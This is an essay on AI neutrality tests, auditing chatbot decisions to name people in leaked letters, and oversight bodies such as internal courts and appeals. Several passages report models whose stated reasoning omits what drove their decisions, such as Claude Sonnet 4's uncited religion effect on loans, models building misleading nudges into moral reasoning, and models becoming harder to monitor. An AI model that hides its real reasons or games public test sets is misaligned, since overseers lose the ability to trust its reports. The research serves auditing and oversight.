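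Readers may distrust a company's model as a grader of its rivals, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one source of disagreement was that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders were therefore applying slightly different standards of even-handedness, and their high agreement doesn't show which standard is right.

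Anthropic still uses the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a refusal rate of 2.1%, down from 5.1%. The score rose because the model handled requests for funny political stories and for persuasion more fairly. With scores this high, the test no longer distinguishes well between good models.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI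 reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers about politics are biased. The test also leaves out web search, which a chatbot would probably need to answer a voter's question about the sheriff candidate. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterm elections, repeats the company's commitment to neutrality but gives no new scores.

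OpenAI tests whether the substance of an answer stays the same whatever the slant of the question, which is a form of same treatment. Anthropic's grader checks whether the answers to both sides are equally strong, which is closer to equal exposure and has a similar weakness. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints. If the evidence on a topic favours one side, an honest model will give that side a stronger answer, just as it will name more of party A's sheriffs.

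### What users perceive

Acceptance is the hardest version of neutrality for a company to grade with its own software, because it depends on what people think. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to assess answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without telling them which model had written each answer. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, reports that users perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

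Republicans and Democrats agreed on this, so it is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. Telling models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so at least part of it is easy to change. But people can perceive a slant in an accurate answer if the facts are awkward for their side. A summary of drunk-driving sheriffs that names 20 from party A and 10 from party B might well look slanted to readers who don't know how many from each party drove drunk.

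Other researchers have measured the opinions models give when asked. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to 46 policy questions with those of 60,000 surveyed Americans. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average. The models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which covers 66 models, concludes that the bias researchers find depends on how they measure it. A single score for a model's politics is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a leaked letter.

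*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to an editor's work, classifying news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. A model that misjudges a source's politics could trust a leak too much or too little, but this test doesn't measure that.

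### The federal demand for neutral models

The US government has made neutrality a commercial issue. A July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was promoting its even-handedness as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without giving guidance on how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid government censorship.

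The definition of neutrality matters because a company could satisfy one version by violating another. If party A had ten more drunk-driving politicians than party B, an agency that looked only at how many politicians from each party a model exposed would penalise a model that named them all. The company could even out the counts by having the model withhold the names of ten from party A.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise speculative and contrasts it with the different but real problem that the Oversight Board documented. A biased decision about whom to expose may not fit the proposal easily either, because a model that summarised every letter accurately but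 left out the names of one party's drunk drivers would state nothing false.

### Answering evenly and exposing evenly

The tests described here cover different parts of neutrality, and only the swap test on invented letters measures decisions to expose someone.

| Test | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The side that the user wants help with | Whether both answers are equally helpful |
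| OpenAI | The slant of the question | Five kinds of bias in the answer |
| Polarization Research Lab | The model and the topic | The slant that Americans perceive |
| Oversight Board | The government or leader | Refusals to criticise, and opinions |
| Swap test on letters | The politician's party | Whether the model names him |

A model could score 98% for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for both parties, yet still name one party's candidates more often when summarising leaked letters that users paste in. Essay requests are openly political, so a developer can train a model to handle them carefully. A request to summarise a letter looks like routine office work, and the candidate's party may appear only once, in the campaign letterhead.

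Users are also much less likely to notice uneven exposure. A user who suspects an essay is one-sided can ask for the opposite essay and compare the two, but a voter who gets a summary naming the sheriff candidate has no matching letter about his opponent to test. Developers could easily write pairs of matching letters, and 200 pairs would be a small addition to the 1,350 that Anthropic already runs.

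## What would make a model's judgment auditable

A voter who reads one summary of one letter can't tell whether the model would have named the opponent too, and neither can the sheriff candidate. An auditor could find out for both of them. She might work for a regulator, a newspaper or the developer itself, and she would need five things:

- the rule in force, meaning the exact policy on that day and any instructions that the company running the chatbot had added
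- the facts the model had, including the letter, the request and anything it found in a search
- the decision, including which details the model revealed
- the reasons the model gave
- a way to rerun the case, which requires the exact model version and settings

An auditor needs the rule the model was given, the facts it had, and a way to rerun the case. Without the rule, she can't distinguish a model that misapplied a sensible policy from one that followed a bad policy. If she can't see the facts, she may blame the model for overlooking something that wasn't in its input. She needs to rerun the case because the decision may vary between runs. If the model names a candidate in only 60% of runs, a confident explanation of why it named him is misleading. Developers also retire old models, so a complaint that arrives a year later may concern a model that nobody can run any more.

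Explaining one decision is different from auditing a system. A candidate whom the model names wants to know why, while a regulator wants to know whether the model names some people more readily than others. Suppose the model names party A's candidate because he would command armed officers, but withholds the name of party B's candidate because medical treatment is private. Either reason would satisfy someone who saw only that case, and a bias toward one party becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. But a low error rate doesn't help someone the model exposed by mistake, so he also needs an explanation of his own case.

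### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) provides a way to measure whether a model's explanation is faithful. The explanation should give as reasons all the facts that change the model's answers when altered, and only those facts.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that the models leave out of their stated reasoning. They asked seven models, mostly from 2025, to decide on 1,336 job, 2,500 loan and 1,500 university applications and to write out their reasoning. Another model made two versions of each application that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers counted a feature as a hidden influence if it significantly shifted the decisions and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

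Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. Models also varied in openness, with Grok 4.1 Fast bringing up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

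The loan result is strong evidence that religion affected Claude's lending, but weaker evidence that it changed the decision for any single applicant. The published figures imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. The researchers ran each version only once, so many of those changes were probably chance, and an auditor couldn't tell a particular applicant that he was refused a loan because of his religion. Where chance changed the decision, the model left out no real reason by not mentioning religion.

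Reading the reasoning may help even less with moral questions, which public-interest judgments resemble. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined 500 cases in which a model gave in to a misleading nudge, such as a claim that an authority favoured the wrong answer. On factual questions, the model worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one about 35% of the time, and a reader could spot that contradiction. On moral questions, the model built the nudge into its reasoning about 82% of the time, so there was no contradiction to find. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and found that bias in their reasoning was mostly only moderately correlated with bias in their answers (below 0.6).

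Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful reasons. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a stray word or a user's opinion into questions and checked whether the answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out otherwise. In two small models, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. If half the insertions changed the answer and the model mentioned half of them overall, a correlation of 0.664 would mean it correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion about 83% of the time. But the training carried over poorly between the two kinds of insertion, so a model trained to mention the influence of stray words might still omit the influence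 of a party label.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to how the strongest models work, because these models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps and can better control what they write.

### What written reasons do for judges and editors

People's reasons can be just as incomplete. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran the original war crimes experiment, which Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o. They found that sympathy for the defendant influenced the federal judges more than precedent did, but the judges' written explanations discussed precedent and policy and left out the defendant's character. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to explain its decision in a similar paragraph, and thought the model's reasons and the people's were about equally clear and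 sophisticated. An auditor therefore can't treat a well-written explanation as evidence of what decided the case.

Even reasons that a judge writes after deciding are useful. An appeal court can check whether they support the result under the law, whatever first led her to it, and the losing side knows what to dispute. The reasons also bind her to some extent. If she writes that recent treatment matters because a sheriff carries a gun, she will find it awkward to ignore that when the other political party's candidate comes before her. Sometimes a judge can't find a respectable reason for the result she wanted and has to change the result. Writing down her reasons before publication constrains an editor in many of the same ways.

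A model's reasons can also give a reviewer something to check and the candidate something to dispute. But they don't commit the model to deciding later cases the same way, because it usually can't see in a new conversation what it wrote in an earlier one. They may also change within a single case. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), small models acting as judges substantially rewrote their explanations after seeing a label for the answer, even when they kept the same verdict. For a model's reasons to count in the next case, somebody has to store them and compare the two decisions.

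### Nossel's criticism and Anthropic's case for judgment

In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* (early 2026), Nossel objected that Anthropic had told Claude how to behave without giving users any rights. The constitution offers no appeal, remedy or outside review. Anthropic also doesn't appear to plan to give users reasons when Claude's principles conflict, since Claude is supposed to weigh them in the background. Nossel wants users and anyone else a model affects to get clear rules, an explanation of decisions that materially affect them and a way to contest those decisions. She sits on Meta's Oversight Board, so she is recommending the kind of institution she belongs to, but she has also spent four years helping to write such explanations.

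In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to say when it is declining a task, but they let it withhold its reasons if it thinks that prudent. They also want its visible reasoning to reflect what really drives its behaviour. That is the right aim, though Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, fell short of it in decisions about loans.

Anthropic defends relying on a model's judgment by arguing that nobody can write rules for every situation, and that a model will handle unfamiliar cases better if it understands why a principle exists. When Anthropic announced its constitution, it acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and it keeps such rules for a few extreme dangers.

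This is a good defence of judgment, but it doesn't answer Nossel. Courts also rely on judgment, but they publish their reasons and allow appeals. A decision that rests on judgment probably needs review more than one that follows a rule, because the person it harms can't check it against the text of a rule. Askell and colleagues themselves describe Claude's answers as more like policies than individual choices, and suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. If one answer is effectively a policy for thousands of people, outsiders have a stronger claim to see how Anthropic reviews it.

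Outside reviewers would also need a standard that the company can't change at will. Shany points out in *In Claude We Trust?* that the constitution never mentions human rights by name, although its 2023 predecessor referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A reviewer with only the constitution's list of values could not draw on the decades of rulings that European judges use when privacy and access to information conflict.

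### A record of each factor

A developer could require the model to fill in a form before it decides. The form would contain a published list of factors, perhaps adapted from the European one, and the model would note which facts it relied on and whether each counted for or against naming the person. A reviewer could then spot an invented fact, a missing factor, or a fact that counted for naming one party's candidate but against naming the other's.

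This is what an invented developer's record for the original clinic letter might look like:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | No. 4471, three weeks before the election |
| Request | Summarise a pasted letter and name the man in it |
| Rule in force | Privacy policy, version 7: name a person in connection with health only if the public interest outweighs the harm |
| Model | Exact version number; temperature 1; five runs |
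| Facts supplied | Candidate for sheriff; treatment for alcohol dependence four years ago; no sign that his work suffered |
| Facts unknown | Whether the letter is genuine; who leaked it; whether he has made public claims about drinking |
| For naming him | He seeks an armed public office; the treatment is fairly recent |
| Against naming him | Medical treatment; no misconduct; other officers may avoid clinics |
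| Result of five runs | Three name him, two don't |
| Immediate answer | Summary without his name or the clinic's; case goes to a reviewer |
| Reviewer's decision | Withhold the name, because nothing connects the treatment to his work |
| What would change it | Evidence of drinking on duty, or a false public claim of sobriety |
| Named in 50 reruns | Original 29; other party 30; twenty years 11; on duty 49 |
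| Notice to the user | The reviewer's reason and a way to appeal |
| Storage | Delete the letter after the reruns and the record after six months |

The model could choose its decision first and fill in the form to match, as judges can with a list of factors. The reruns partly check for this. The model recorded that recent treatment counted in favour of naming the candidate, and it named him much less often when the treatment was twenty years old, so this entry is probably true. An auditor could also give the completed form, without the letter, to fresh runs of the model. If they usually reached a different result, something missing from the form must have influenced the original decision.

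The reruns took 200 extra calls to the model, so a developer would probably reserve them for disputed cases and a random sample. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the developer would be building a file of people's illnesses, debts and affairs, including the ones it had decided nobody should see. A thief who copied that file could do far more harm than a single summary could.

The developer can reduce this risk by recording roles instead of names, restricting access and deleting the letter. But anyone in the county could still identify the person from "candidate for sheriff, treated four years ago". Deleting the letter also means that nobody can repeat the exact case unless the user or the candidate supplies it again. The developer could keep a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text, so that an auditor could check whether a letter supplied later was the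 same one. An invented letter with the same facts would be enough for most audits, so the developer should keep real letters no longer than an appeal requires.

### Public test cases and error rates

Invented test cases avoid the privacy problem. A developer could publish a fixed set, with the answers that editors from both parties expect, and run every new model version on it. It should publish both how often the model exposes someone it should protect and how often it withholds something the public should know, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. For cases such as the original letter, where no answer is clearly right, the developer could publish how often the model named the person and whether that changed with his party.

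Such a set of cases would catch a partisan lean or a shift toward secrecy after an update. It would be less useful for rare errors. If a model made 10 mistakes in 200 clear cases, its true error rate on cases like these would probably be between 2% and 9%. Even if it made none, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 mistakes in 100,000 requests. The set would mainly require editors' time. Ten editors spending five minutes on each of the 200 cases would need about 167 hours altogether.

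An auditor could add cases automatically using Arcuschin and colleagues' method. When they instructed a model to secretly follow a bias, the method detected the bias in 85% of tests. But it can detect an influence only if a person or another model has proposed testing for it. For example, an auditor who swapped only the parties would not notice that a model protected patients of religious clinics more than patients of public ones.

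Publishing the cases also lets a developer train its model to pass them without improving its judgment elsewhere. An independent body could keep a second set private and compare the model's scores on the two sets. The public couldn't check the private cases while they were in use, but the body could publish them each year and write replacements.

### Sending close cases to people

In the sample record, a split among five runs sent the case to a reviewer. A developer who refers every case on which five runs don't all give the same answer will refer about 94% of evenly balanced cases, 67% of those in which the model gives one answer 80% of the time, and 23% of those in which it gives one answer 95% of the time. This rule catches decisions that would otherwise depend on chance, but it misses mistakes the model makes consistently, such as naming the private citizen in every run.

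Referral also takes a lot of reviewers' time. If a chatbot received 100,000 such requests and referred 5% of them, reviewers would need more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. A reporter on a deadline may not be able to wait, so the model should give her a summary without the name in the meantime.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because referral lets another stranger read the candidate's medical letter, and the user may not expect anyone to see the conversation. The reviewer may also decide wrongly, as the nine judges in Naomi Campbell's case showed. But referral makes someone responsible for the decision and for answering questions about it. The developer should hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has decided, because otherwise she may just approve it.

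### An appeal for the person exposed

On social media, the candidate can see the post and complain. If a chatbot names him in a private conversation, he will probably never know. The developer could notify him, but that might reveal that a reporter had the letter and help him find out who leaked it.

He could still have a right like the one he has against Google. If he heard that voters were learning about his treatment from a chatbot, he could ask the developer to stop it from naming him in that context. The appeal would catch mistakes that no test on the text could find, such as relying on a forged letter or confusing him with a patient of the same name. It would also let him report that his circumstances had changed, for example if he lost the election and returned to private life.

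A large developer might need a substantial staff to handle requests if it received nearly as many as Google does. It would also have to keep a list of the facts it had agreed to suppress, which would be another sensitive file. Even a successful appeal couldn't undo the effect of a summary that had already reached ten thousand voters.

Politicians might use the appeals process to hide things from voters, who wouldn't know that anyone had appealed. Reviewers should therefore have to consider the public interest even if nobody argues for it. The developer should also publish anonymised totals of appeals by type of office and political party, a breakdown that Meta's counts of newsworthiness allowances lack. Users should be able to appeal against refusals too, because otherwise every successful appeal would make the model disclose less.

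### A court inside the company

Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that developers set up internal courts to interpret their models' rules. A case would go through several stages:

1. A user presses a button to flag an answer and describes the problem in a few sentences. The model can also flag cases in which it is unsure how to apply its rules.
2. An AI system selects complaints that involve unclear or conflicting rules, aren't settled by earlier rulings and could affect many users.
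3. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time employees decides which of these to hear, and invites the public to submit arguments.
4. The court publishes its decision and reasons in plain language.
5. The developer uses the ruling to train the next model, and current models can consult it when a similar case arises.

Suppose many users complain that a model left candidates' names out of summaries of medical records. The court could take the original clinic letter and rule that treatment doesn't justify naming a candidate unless something suggests that the candidate's work suffered. The developer could then give later models the ruling and its reasons as precedent. An auditor could test whether those models follow it on new facts, such as a judge's treatment for depression. Such rulings would settle recurring ambiguities that a list of factors leaves open, but a badly reasoned ruling would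 spread as widely as a good one.

Darmon and Reed think Meta's Oversight Board largely failed because its rulings applied only to identical posts in similar contexts, Meta could reject its broader recommendations, and its members worked part-time. The Board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both Board members, draw a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, and by the Board's own count it has wholly or partly adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. A recommendation can change a policy that covers millions of posts, so the number of cases understates the Board's influence.

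The two proposals differ most on independence. Darmon and Reed want the court inside the company because its members need technical knowledge and their rulings have to change the model, though they are open to outside members later. Yoshino and Lemos want overseers with secure funding and fixed terms, whose decisions bind the company. Employees could probably settle most questions about clinic letters fairly. But if the letter concerned a senator who was drafting a law to regulate the company, nobody should have to trust its employees to decide whether to expose him. An outside panel could take such cases and check a random sample of the rest, though this would cause more delay and let more people see private information.

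The internal court would also hear a lopsided set of complaints. A reporter who can't get the candidate's name can flag the conversation, but the candidate can't, because he has never seen it. If most cases came from users who wanted more information, the rulings could gradually favour disclosure even if the court decided each case carefully. Requiring a minimum number of complaints, which Darmon and Reed suggest as a first filter, would make this worse, because a private citizen's letter may harm only one person. The court should therefore accept cases from people who have learned that a model exposed them, and from privacy groups acting for those who haven't.
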